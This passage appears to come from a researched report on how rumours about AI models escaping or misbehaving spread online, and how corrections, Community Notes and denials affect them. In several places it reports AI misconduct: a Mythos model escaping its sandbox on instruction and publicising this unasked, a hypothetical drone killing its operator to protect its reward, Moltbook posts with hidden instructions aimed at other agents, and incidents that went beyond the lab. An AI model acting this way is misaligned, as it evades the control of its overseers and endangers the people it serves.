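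The study does not show that frightened people make AI rumours less alarming. It tested one link of a chain, and the stressful speech had nothing to do with triclosan. Popovic and colleagues suggest that people may become more alert to bad news when the risk itself causes the stress. A person alarmed by a report of an escaped model is in that position.

### Mythos and the National Security Agency

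In June 2026 a rumour spread that Anthropic's Mythos model had hacked the US National Security Agency (NSA). Its main versions are public, so readers can see what each one left out.

The underlying event was a test that Finley (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. According to an unnamed official, Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had used Mythos to test highly secure government systems. The model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. Exploiting a vulnerability is a separate step from finding it, and can be much harder.

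The claim had become public on 11 June, before the official spoke. Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was at a hearing, arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release. He said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the Pentagon's Cyber Command.

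If the official's account is right, the distinction between finding weaknesses and breaking in had disappeared by this point. It is unclear whether Rudd or Warner dropped it, or whether the official was understating the result. Warner's version supported an argument for mandatory testing, while an official might prefer the public to think that classified systems had not been breached. The NSA declined to comment to Finley.

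The Economist then quoted Warner's remark in an article about US restrictions on Mythos. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* confirms that the quotation was accurate. But at the hearing, Warner had made the remark as part of an argument about testing. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, later acknowledged that he had quoted it without caveats, so readers weren't told that this was a test under particular conditions.

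Over the following weekend, social media users rephrased the quotation as "NSA confirms a breach". The word "breach" suggested an intruder and obscured the NSA's part in the test. The new wording also left out Warner, which made a senator's account of a private conversation look like an official announcement. *It happened to a friend of a friend* describes experiments on this kind of error, in which people shared a rumour from memory and often reported its source inaccurately.

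News headlines were not much more careful. On 21 June, Lenta.ru ran the headline *Нейросеть взломала засекреченные данные Агентства национальной безопасности США* (2026), Russian for "Neural network hacked the US National Security Agency's classified data". The article's summary named Warner and The Economist but changed "our classified systems" to the NSA's. IBTimes UK ran the headline *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, but acknowledged in the text that no government agency had publicly confirmed the claim.

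The contrast between weeks and hours survived retelling much better than the caveats did. Allport and Postman had seen something similar when people passed on a description of a picture in which a boy was stealing and a man was "remonstrating" with him. The unusual word caught each listener's attention and passed unchanged through the whole chain. Warner's phrase was also easy to remember, and people online could copy it exactly. Social media users can therefore repeat a quotation word for word and still mislead readers about what it refers to.

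Joshi tried to put the caveats back. "It would be a mistake to read that literally, I think," he wrote on X, adding that the result "surely" depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. This was an informed guess about what had happened in the test. An editor at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, told Straight Arrow that such clarifications often don't go viral.

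Straight Arrow was right that nobody had hacked the NSA from outside. But in the same article it accepted that Warner's comments suggest Mythos did get into classified systems during the exercise. Someone who read only the headline could easily conclude that nothing important had happened, which would be another false rumour. The basic context was already public, since eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* had described the agency using the model to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

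### The drone that killed its operator

Careful readers could have found the context of Warner's remark, but in a well-known case from 2023, the most important qualifier was missing from the first public version of the claim.

At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in the UK, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described what sounded like a simulated test of a drone that was supposed to destroy enemy missile sites. In his account, a human operator sometimes told the drone to stop, and the drone killed the operator for getting in its way. When its trainers taught it not to do that, it attacked the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. The story illustrates a real problem, which is that a system rewarded only for destroying targets has an incentive to remove anything that stops it.

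The society published an account of the talk, and a screenshot of it spread on social media. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023), one widely shared post stated that the Air Force had trained a drone and that "the AI then started attacking the human operators". The post omitted the word "simulation", which was still in the attached screenshot, so anyone who read only the post could think that people had died.

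On 2 June the society added a correction. Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke", and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. There had been no simulation, so the version in the screenshot was already wrong. The society's account of the talk did not say that the scenario was hypothetical.

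An Air Force spokesperson said that Colonel Hamilton's comments "were taken out of context". This doesn't fit well with Hamilton's own explanation that he made the mistake in the talk. The online reaction was careless, but believing the simulation story before 2 June was fairly reasonable, because the source was a senior officer with a relevant job and a professional body had published the account. Some experts were sceptical from the start, according to a BBC report that Full Fact cites. Full Fact could not verify which simulations the Air Force had run, but it found no evidence for the incident as first described.

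### Facebook's chatbots, an email and Moltbook

In other cases the retellers mainly got the motive wrong. In 2017 researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to negotiate over books, hats and balls. The training gave the bots no reason to stick to English, and they drifted into a shorthand that looked like gibberish. For example, "i can i i everything else" meant roughly "I'll have three, and you have everything else." *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Telegraph headline announcing that Facebook had shut the robots down after they invented their own language. Many reports filled in the missing reason by suggesting that the company had been afraid, which suited a story about rebellious machines. In fact the researchers had changed the settings because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and the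 research continued.

The email story of April 2026 also had a real event behind it. Anthropic had just announced Mythos Preview, and Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company was holding it back from general release. News stories then described how the model had escaped and emailed a researcher who was eating a sandwich in a park. Anthropic's technical report on the model did describe the email and the sandwich, but it also explained that an earlier version of the model had been instructed, as part of a test, to try to get out of its sandbox and contact the researcher. Retellings could easily sharpen the sandwich detail and lose the instruction. The instruction doesn't make the result harmless, because the model also publicised its success in ways that nobody had asked for.

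In early 2026, attention turned to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents could post and humans could only watch. Some agents appeared to want encrypted channels that people couldn't read, and one science website's headline warned of a "total purge" of humanity. Kahn thinks the bots were probably imitating science fiction and human posts on sites like Reddit. A researcher examined the three most viral screenshots about private channels. Two led back to human accounts marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. Dhruv Batra, who had worked on the 2017 experiment, said the bots' training data no doubt included the news coverage of it, and called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo". Each post could also influence the next bot that read it, so the bots themselves had become part of the chain of retelling.

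Kahn's account is only partly reassuring. Part of it depends on the view that language models learn very little by reinforcement (from rewards for success), which probably understates how heavily labs relied on it by 2026. Kahn also points out that an agent with access to real tools could do damage whether it was plotting or only imitating a plot. Security researchers found other problems that received less attention than the supposed conspiracy. In one analysis, 2.6% of posts contained hidden instructions designed to make other bots take actions that might compromise their users' data.

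### The qualifiers that disappear

When people retold the Mythos and NSA rumour, they left out that the event was a test. In the email story, they left out the instruction to try. The same happened to some extent on Moltbook, where readers couldn't see what users had told their bots to write. In the drone story, people left out that the scenario was hypothetical.

People retelling a story also easily leave out that the safeguards were off. This detail wasn't clearly central to any of these five stories, but it matters for many reports of laboratory tests, including reports of Anthropic's three intrusions. It is probably even easier to lose than the other details, because it seems worth repeating only to someone who knows what the safeguards normally do.

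All four qualifiers are easy to cut. They usually come in a phrase such as "in a test" or "after researchers told it to", and the sentence still works without it and becomes more exciting. The remaining words describe a machine acting on its own, which is what people expect of a dangerous machine from films. Once levelling has removed the condition, assimilation adds a motive.

Some qualifiers matter more than others. If a scenario was hypothetical, the event never happened, and the story is at most an argument about what could happen. If the safeguards were off, the result may not apply to the product the public uses. If the model was told to try, that mostly changes what the event implies about its motives. A model that can break out of a sandbox on request could also do so later if it misunderstood an instruction or had a reason of its own.

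People who want to calm a rumour can also lose details. Saying "it was only a test" leaves out what the model did beyond its instructions and whether the test stayed inside the laboratory. In the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the tests went beyond the laboratory.

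## How far and how fast rumours travel

A rumour can stop spreading long before everyone has heard it, because people who know it keep meeting others who know it too and lose interest in telling it. D. J. Daley and D. G. Kendall modelled this mathematically in 1965. Their model does not include whether a rumour is true, so it can serve as a baseline for studies that compare true rumours with false ones.

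### The Daley–Kendall model

The model divides a fixed population into three groups. Ignorants haven't heard the rumour, spreaders have heard it and are telling people, and stiflers have heard it but no longer tell anyone. People meet at random, and only meetings that involve a spreader change anything:

- When a spreader meets an ignorant, the ignorant becomes a spreader.
- When a spreader meets a stifler, the spreader becomes a stifler.
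- When two spreaders meet, both become stiflers.

Belen and Pearce (2004), in *Rumours with General Initial Conditions*, write these rules as equations for a very large population. Let i, s and r be the proportions of ignorants, spreaders and stiflers, which add up to 1:

di/dt = −is

ds/dt = −s(1 − 2i)

dr/dt = s(1 − i)

The product i × s represents meetings between spreaders and ignorants, each of which turns an ignorant into a spreader. Spreaders drop out when they meet anyone who already knows the rumour, which happens at the rate s(1 − i). Subtracting these losses from the gains gives the second equation. The number of spreaders therefore grows while more than half the population is ignorant, and shrinks afterwards.

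Dividing the second equation by the first removes time. For a rumour that starts with one person in a large population, the result is

s = 2(1 − i) + ln i

The rumour is over when s returns to zero, which happens when i is about 0.203. So about a fifth of the population never hears it. In a population of 1,000, the formula gives these stages:

| Have not heard it | Spreading it | Stopped spreading it |
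|---|---|---|
| 999 | 1 | 0 |
| 900 | 95 | 5 |
| 700 | 243 | 57 |
| 500 | 307 | 193 |
| 300 | 196 | 504 |
| 203 | 0 | 797 |

Starting with more people who know the rumour barely reduces the number who never hear it. If 100 of the 1,000 people know it at the start, about 201 still never hear it under the same equations. Belen and Pearce also consider the extreme case where almost everyone starts as a spreader. Even then, about 37% of the few people who hadn't heard the rumour at the start never hear it, because the spreaders mostly meet each other and stop spreading it.

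### Epidemics and thresholds

In standard epidemic models, people recover after a while, regardless of whom they meet. An outbreak dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average, and its final size depends on how infectious the disease is. In the simplest model, about 42% of the population escape infection if each early case infects 1.5 others on average, but only about 6% do if each infects three.

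In the Daley–Kendall model, a rumour can spread without a minimum level of catchiness, because the first spreader meets almost nobody who already knows it. The rumour eventually reaches about 80% of people. A catchier rumour spreads faster but reaches no more people, because the model uses the same rate for passing the rumour on and for losing interest.

The Daley–Kendall model is clearly wrong for social media. Most sharing cascades (the trees of reposts that grow from one original post) die out early and a few grow explosively, according to *Characterizing Information Propagation in Social Media with Branching Processes*. One reason the model fails is that it assumes everyone who hears a rumour spreads it, while most people who read a post do nothing.

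Threshold models assume that people pass on a rumour only after a certain share of their contacts have, rather than after a single exposure. That share is the person's threshold. Someone who follows ten accounts and has a threshold of 0.3 will repost a claim only after three of those accounts have. In these models, a rumour can spread quickly through a close-knit group, whose members follow the same accounts, but fail to spread beyond it.

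Many people would probably hesitate to repeat an escape claim after seeing it only once, but three posts copied from the same leaker would count as three exposures.

The independent cascade model assumes that each exposure to a story has its own fixed chance of leading a person to share it. *Social Contagion* (2012), a study of Twitter and the news-sharing site Digg, reports that sharing on Digg departed from this model, and that this kept stories from spreading nearly as far as the model predicts. Repeat exposures presumably added less than the first. Counting how many times people have seen an AI rumour is therefore a risky way to predict how far it will spread.

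### True and false rumours on Twitter

The best-known measurements come from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), which covers about 126,000 cascades on Twitter (now X) from 2006 to 2017. The cascades comprised more than 4.5 million tweets by about 3 million people.

To label the cascades, the researchers collected verdicts from six fact-checking sites, including Snopes and PolitiFact. The six sites agreed 95–98% of the time. The researchers then searched for replies that linked to one of these sites, found the tweet each one answered, and traced its retweets. If ten people independently tweeted the same claim, it counted as one rumour with ten cascades.

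A cascade's size is the number of users in it, and its depth is the number of retweets between the original post and the most distant user. Its maximum breadth is the largest number of users at any one depth. If 1,000 people retweet a post directly and nobody retweets it from them, the cascade has a depth of 1.

False rumours did better than true ones on all three measures. True rumours rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True rumours took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and 20 times as long to reach a depth of 10. They never went deeper than 10, while some false cascades reached a depth of 19.

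People who spread false rumours had fewer followers on average, so large accounts could not explain why those rumours spread more than true ones. Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true rumours, after controlling for the original poster's followers, activity, account age and other factors. Automated accounts sped up true and false rumours about equally, so people seem to be responsible for the difference.

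*A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) found a similar gap on Twitter in Chile during mass protests and the Covid-19 pandemic. False content took two hours to reach a size that took true content six hours. The evidence was stronger for a difference in size than for differences in depth or breadth.

### Comparing cascades of the same size

A cascade that reaches more people has more opportunities to be deep and broad. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) therefore compared true and false cascades of equal size, using the same data as Vosoughi and colleagues, and the structural differences almost entirely disappeared. In Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), Ugander gives the example of a true story and a false story that each reached 100 people, where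 nobody could tell which was which from the pattern of sharing alone.

Juul and Ugander also compared cascades of petitions, videos, pictures and news, and those still differed in structure after matching, so the method doesn't erase every difference.

In *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul explains the result with simple contagion models. A cascade of four people always requires three successful transmissions. The first person might tell the other three, or each might tell the next. A catchier claim makes three transmissions more likely, but in these models catchiness doesn't affect which pattern they form. So if false rumours differ only in being catchier, they will produce more large cascades, but those cascades will have the same shapes as any others of their size.

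A modest difference in catchiness can have a large effect on how far a claim spreads. Suppose each person who shares a true claim prompts 0.5 further shares on average. The expected cascade, including the original post, is 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2 posts. If a false claim is 70% catchier, each share prompts 0.85 further shares on average, and the expected cascade is 1/(1 − 0.85), or nearly 7 posts, more than three times as many. These numbers are only illustrative.

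Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media*, analysed 126,301 Twitter cascades. Sharing of both true and false rumours declined over time, but faster for false ones, so a false rumour's advantage depends partly on when someone measures it. Sharing also declined with depth in the cascade, but less for false rumours, which Pröllochs and Feuerriegel attribute to herding.

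### Which claims get counted

Fact-checkers mostly check true claims when somebody has reason to doubt them. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite figures showing that only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts and 29% of Snopes' are "true" or "mostly true". An ordinary report that a lab has released a model, which everyone believes and many people share, would never be checked. The 2018 study therefore compares false rumours with contested true ones, and can't show that falsehood spreads faster than news in general.

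Vosoughi and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, the possibility that professional fact-checkers happened to choose unusually viral falsehoods. They had three students separately check claims that an algorithm had found in English-language tweets from 2016, leaving out anything the fact-checking sites had already covered. The students agreed on 90% of the 13,240 cascades, and among those, false rumours again spread farther and faster than true ones. This is good evidence against that possibility, although the algorithm was still designed to find rumours.

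Samples chosen by ordinary users give the opposite result. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2022), in *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, studied 15,256 tweets from the pilot of Birdwatch, a scheme in which volunteers wrote notes on other people's posts. Misleading tweets received about 37% fewer retweets than the others, after allowing for the author's following and other factors. Hardly anyone outside the pilot could see the notes, so they probably didn't cause the gap. The volunteers tended to pick posts from influential accounts, which may partly explain it. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) also found that misleading posts received fewer retweets, even with controls for the author's influence.

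The Birdwatch sample also has an unusual selection of tweets. Only 872 of them, under 6%, had a note calling them not misleading. Someone had thought each of these worth defending, so they were hardly typical true tweets either.

Wack and Warren's data show how much the selection matters. They collected posts from early 2026 that X users had asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, to verify. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of these posts and judged 51.4% of those to be true. Grok makes mistakes, but a second AI system agreed with about four in five of its verdicts in a smaller sample. Claims that users doubt seem to be true far more often than claims on which fact-checkers publish verdicts.

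Altay, Berriche and Acerbi list "falsehoods spread faster than the truth" among common misconceptions about misinformation, because the result depends on how researchers define misinformation. They are right that it isn't a general law, but on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, people passed on false rumours more readily than contested claims that turned out to be true. The evidence doesn't support the idea that false rumours also travel by a distinctive route. Once we know how many people have shared an escape claim, a long chain of reposts is no sign that it is false.

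### Do people prefer to pass on threats?

Escape claims may spread more easily because they are frightening. The triclosan experiment partly supports this, since statements of harm outlasted statements of safety as people retold them. But those volunteers had to pass something on, whereas social media users can choose to share nothing, and the evidence on what they choose is mixed.

*Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* measured the balance of positive and negative words in rumour cascades. True rumours spread more when the language was negative, while false rumours spread more when it was positive. For false rumours, compared with true ones, a shift of one standard deviation towards positive wording was associated with a 61% larger cascade and a 38% longer lifetime. A simple preference for bad news would produce the opposite pattern among false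 rumours.

Positive and negative words are a poor measure of threat, though. A post announcing that a model has "broken free" might well score as positive, depending on the word list.

*Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts* (2023) addresses a more direct question, using posts from the Birdwatch pilot. Misleading posts that people found easy to believe spread more, and those they considered harmful spread less. Harmfulness is also an imperfect measure of whether a post is about a threat, since bad medical advice can be harmful without frightening anyone. Still, the result counts against the view that alarming falsehoods spread however implausible they are.

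Vosoughi and colleagues offer novelty as another explanation. They compared rumours with a sample of the tweets that users had seen in the previous 60 days, and found that false rumours differed more than true ones from what users had been reading. Replies to false rumours also contained more words of surprise and disgust. They mention fear as well in the abstract, but the differences they report in the text are for surprise and disgust. They caution that they haven't shown that novelty causes sharing.

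None of these studies gives a reliable figure for how much a threat adds to sharing. Novelty may matter as much for AI rumours. If so, the first report of an escaped model should spread further than the fifth, even if the fifth is more serious.

### The route from leaker to aggregator

Rumours about new AI models follow a fairly regular route on X, according to Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (August 2026). A rumour might begin with a post from "leo", a leaker with more than 34,000 followers whom Axios considers reliable. "Chubby", an account with more than 130,000 followers that collects AI news and gossip, picks it up. An AI writer, investor or chief executive then adds speculation, and soon many people are discussing the rumour and their own theories about it.

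Other accounts add their own discoveries. TestingCatalog posts signs of unreleased features, and Tibor Blaho finds clues by taking software apart. Some of this is real research, and it can be right. One rumour in the Axios article was that Anthropic was testing a successor to its Fable 5 model, probably called Fable 5.1. By November, Anthropic's public model was Fable 5.2, so a successor had arrived. Another rumour was a theory from Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Anthropic had finished training Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. AI news accounts shared this theory with siren emojis, although outsiders had no way to test it.

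These rumours were about releases, and claims about escapes may start elsewhere. The claim about Mythos and the National Security Agency, for example, came from a senator and then a magazine, but it also depended on a few sources that many people follow.

The Daley–Kendall model assumes a closed population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, as *Theory of rumour spreading in complex social networks* (2008) explains. On X, one post from Chubby can reach tens of thousands of people at once, while most users' posts reach very few. Audiences also overlap, so someone who follows AI closely may see the same rumour six times in an hour, while a neighbour who doesn't use X never sees it. The population isn't closed either, because journalists can carry the rumour to readers who have never heard of leo.

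The model also assumes that people stop spreading a rumour when they find that others have already heard it, which fits aggregators poorly. A person who tells a friend an old rumour notices that the friend is bored, but an aggregator with 130,000 followers mostly hears from the people who are interested, so it has little reason to stop.

*Detecting False Rumors from Retweet Dynamics on Social Media* (2022) found that, on average, 0.27% of a user's followers reshared a tweet. At that rate, roughly 90 of leo's followers would repost a rumour, compared with roughly 350 of Chubby's. The true rate may well be different for large accounts, but the gap suggests why a leaker would want an aggregator's attention. The same study found that about 95% of the tweets in an average cascade were not retweeted any further.

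Cascades on social media are often wide and shallow. *How did Ebola information spread on twitter* found that an average of 91% of retweets came directly from the original post. *Social Contagion* likewise found that when a well-connected user joins a cascade, it becomes much broader but not much deeper. A small share of accounts can also do most of the sharing. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) summarises a study by Baribi-Bartov and colleagues of Twitter around the 2020 US election, in which 0.3% of accounts shared 80% of the fake news.

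AI rumours change when an aggregator writes a new post about a leak, and again when a commentator writes about the aggregator's post. Reposts copy the original words exactly, so thousands of them may add no distortion. The wording that two or three people choose can therefore matter more than everything their followers do. If an aggregator such as Chubby leaves out "in a test", all the reposts will leave it out too.

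Cascade studies can miss the most important steps in a rumour's spread. Vosoughi and colleagues counted each new tweet of a claim as the start of a separate cascade. Under that rule, a rumour that went from leo to Chubby to an investor, each writing a new post, would appear as three unrelated shallow cascades.

### Chatbots as a channel

Chatbots can pass on rumours too. Krueger and Osler (2025), in *AI Gossip*, argue that chatbots sometimes gossip, both to users and to other chatbots. They use "gossip" to mean "juicy" talk about an absent person, which isn't common knowledge and usually suggests that the person has broken some norm. They argue that the chatbots' output has the same form as human gossip and can do the same kind of harm, though they don't think chatbots are conscious or have a motive to gossip.

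The main example is Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter. In early 2023 Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft then restricted the chatbot. Over the following months, friends and readers sent Roose screenshots of other companies' chatbots criticising him. Google's Gemini accused him of sensationalism, and Meta's Llama 3 produced a long rant ending "I hate Kevin Roose".

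The rumour probably reached other models through articles and discussions about Sydney in their training data. Krueger and Osler believe that the chatbots added the accusations that Roose had manipulated Sydney, since as far as they know nobody had been making them. It's hard to be sure because so many people had discussed the article online, so the chatbots may have been repeating existing gossip rather than embellishing it.

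A chatbot could pick up a claim about an escaped model from posts and restate it fluently without saying where it came from. Wack and Warren found that only 30% of Grok's answers to verification requests named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence. A user who asks whether a model has escaped may therefore get the same rumour back, now attributed to "reports".

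Chatbots may also slow rumours down. Grok at least answers people who are trying to check a claim. In *MOSAIC* (2025), a simulation of a social network in which AI agents played the users, false news did not spread faster than true news, even without fact-checking. One suggested reason is that the agents were reluctant to share claims they were unsure of. The result may not hold outside the simulation, because an operator could easily instruct an agent to post whatever attracts attention.

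No published study seems to have measured the sharing cascades of AI escape claims. The nearest work may be *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026), which traces cascades among the AI agents on Moltbook. It treats posts as part of one cascade when at least two agents use the same phrase of two to five words. But agents built on the same language model might produce the same phrase without copying it from each other, and the study covers phrases of every kind, not escape claims specifically.

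Researchers could use the confirmed incidents of 2026 to do a better study. They could collect escape claims as they first appear, including the ones that attract no attention, and label them only after the facts are known. They would need to label each part of a claim separately, because a post could have rightly blamed OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face break-in but also claimed without evidence that the models had copied themselves onto the internet.

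## What denials and corrections achieve

A correction can change what people believe, what they share, or how they reason later, and any one of these can change without the others. Someone who learns that the US Air Force never ran the drone simulation may accept this and delete their post, but still feel a year later that military AI has a record of turning on its operators. Most studies measure only one or two of these effects, so the same kind of correction can look effective in one study but not in another.

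### Why a false claim outlasts its correction

Repetition makes a claim more believable even without new evidence. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a 1977 experiment, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate how likely 60 plausible statements were to be true, on a scale from 1 to 7. The students did this three times, two weeks apart, and some statements appeared every time. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, with increases for both true and false statements.

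Half a point is a small gain, and most of it came from the first repetition. Nicholas DiFonzo told TIME's Jeremy Caplan that rumours follow the same pattern, with each further hearing adding less belief than the one before. A correction that restates the rumour is also a further hearing, so the Center for Health Security recommends warning readers before repeating a false claim.

People may keep using a claim to explain events even when they know it has been retracted, which is called the continued influence effect. In experiments that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still drew on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire. They did so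 less when the messages offered another cause, such as arson.

In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, people who had heard a false claim and then a correction still reasoned slightly differently from people who had never heard the claim (a correlation of 0.05). Corrections worked less well when the claim had come from a credible source or people had heard it several times, and better when the source of the claim corrected it.

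The drone story shows why it helps to offer an alternative explanation along with a denial. Saying only that there was no simulation leaves people wondering why a colonel described one. Hamilton's admission that he misspoke explains this, but the Air Force's claim that he was taken out of context does not.

A correction could also make people believe the false claim more strongly, which is called the backfire effect. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported it in 2010, after conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the effect on 52 issues, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people, and found no correction that reliably produced it. The original result came from a few conservatives among 130 students, and the question they answered was long and combined several claims. When Wood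 and Porter asked a simpler question about the weapons, the effect disappeared.

In a later joint study, the four researchers found that fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims made his supporters' beliefs more accurate but hardly changed how they felt about him. Similarly, someone could accept that an escape claim was false without trusting the AI lab any more than before.

### Fact-check links and crowd-written notes

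In *Rumor Cascades* (2014), Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues studied what happened on Facebook when someone answered a rumour with a link to Snopes, using photos that had attracted such links in July and August 2013. People who had shared a false rumour were 4.4 times as likely to delete their copy if it had received a link. The study was observational, so part of this difference may reflect the kind of people whose friends correct them.

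False rumours can keep spreading after someone posts a correction. When a comment on a copy of a false rumour linked to Snopes, resharing dropped shortly afterwards, but about 52% of that copy's reshares still came after the first link. Most copies never received a Snopes link. People shared 140,331 copies of a false rumour about how to recognise a two-way mirror, and only 1,346 comments on it linked to Snopes. Most people who saw the Mythos quotation in The Economist probably also missed Shashank Joshi's later clarification.

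Jokes spread much more widely than sober corrections. People posted 12.7 million copies of a rumour that Facebook would start charging its users. Plain messages explaining the hoax reached about 5,000 copies, while the three most popular parodies reached 8.6 million. Friggeri and colleagues didn't measure whether the parodies changed anyone's mind.

Community Notes, which grew out of the Birdwatch pilot, attaches the correction to the post itself. A note appears publicly only if volunteers who usually disagree rate it helpful. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. They compared each post that received a public note with a weighted average of posts that didn't, choosing the weights so that the average matched the post's growth until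 the note appeared.

After a note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts than expected. Over the post's whole life the reduction was only 11.6%, because much of the sharing had already happened. The speed of the note mattered a great deal:

| Time until the note appeared | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
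| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts that get a quick note may also differ from the rest in other ways, so speed may not explain all of this. Old posts that got the slowest notes gained more views than expected, perhaps because the notes drew attention to them.

Fewer reposts don't necessarily mean less belief. Slaughter and colleagues point out that people may just become less willing to support a post in public. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) summarises separate research on belief, which found that people who see notes are better at identifying misleading posts and trust notes more than bare warning labels. In one experiment, notes worked better against positive rumours, and links to related articles worked better against negative ones. If that holds for AI, notes may do more against rumours of a secret breakthrough than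 against rumours of an escape.

Public notes don't seem to make the people they correct post less misleading content afterwards. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared about 29,000 misleading posts that received public notes with a similar number whose notes never appeared.

Most notes appear late or are never published. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, found that notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, cites an average of 26 hours from other research. A few very late notes can pull an average up, so medians are more informative. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) gives a median of 10.4 hours until someone writes the first note and another 7.2 hours until raters reach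 a verdict. Laprevotte also reports that X published only 91,670 of the 857,256 notes that people and AI systems wrote between November 2025 and August 2026.

Corrections from ordinary users appear much sooner than Community Notes. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that the typical fact-checking reply appeared after about six minutes. But a reply has to compete with all the other replies for attention, while a public note appears with the post wherever people see it.

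AI has sped up the writing of notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe a system they run for X that wrote 52% of the notes shown publicly in June 2026. The number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in the year after X first admitted AI writers. Human volunteers still decide which notes appear, and their time is now the scarce resource. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that people and AI systems submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, while ratings per note fell by 35%.

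Faster notes would help less with escape claims than with most rumours, because there is often no reliable evidence to cite on the first day. In mid-July 2026, a note that there was no public evidence linking OpenAI's models to the Hugging Face break-in would have been accurate, but it would have slowed the spread of a true rumour.

### When a denial works

A company that denies a rumour about itself usually has the best information and also the strongest reason to mislead. In *Source characteristics in denying rumors of organizational closure*, Bordia, DiFonzo and Schulz (2000) found that a denial reduced belief and anxiety more when people considered its source honest. The source's knowledge and status made no overall difference by themselves, although the denial reduced belief most when the source had both and also seemed honest. An AI lab's chief executive has the knowledge and status,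 but those won't make up for a reputation for exaggeration.

The content of a denial also matters, though the evidence is thinner. Bordia, DiFonzo and colleagues ran three laboratory simulations with a rumour about an email virus (*Rumors Denials as Persuasive Messages*). They found some evidence that strong arguments and a calming tone made denials more effective. The wording and the source's credibility made a visible difference only to people who felt that the subject affected them.

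DiFonzo advised Caplan to respond quickly, say what the rumour is, and refute it point by point with evidence. A company that announces its food is safe without mentioning the rumour will make people wonder why it needed to say so. DiFonzo also recommended having a trusted outsider make the case, ideally one with no reason to help. Barack Obama's campaign, for example, could have enlisted a leading conservative to counter the rumour that Obama was a Muslim. An AI lab could similarly let a critic examine its logs.

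Sometimes a company doesn't yet know what happened. Bordia and DiFonzo (2013), in *Rumors during organizational change*, suggest putting boundaries on the uncertainty, for example by explaining how and when managers will make a decision they can't yet announce. A lab could say that a model reached the internet on Saturday, that staff have stopped it, and that they are still checking which computers it contacted. People would then have fewer questions to speculate about.

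A company's denial or correction probably works only on people who already have some trust in the company. Bordia and DiFonzo describe a study of a firm that was making drastic job cuts. Employees who trusted management tended to spread rumours when they were anxious or uncertain, but those who distrusted it spread rumours regardless. Clearing up the facts would have done little to stop the employees who distrusted management.

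The University of Queensland's *The boomerang effect of rumour denials*, which describes a 2002–2004 research project, states that a simple denial can often increase belief in a rumour. This was the project's premise, not its result, and the later failure to find backfire effects is a good reason to doubt that it happens often. A denial can still do harm by telling people about a rumour they had never heard.

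### What "no comment" reveals

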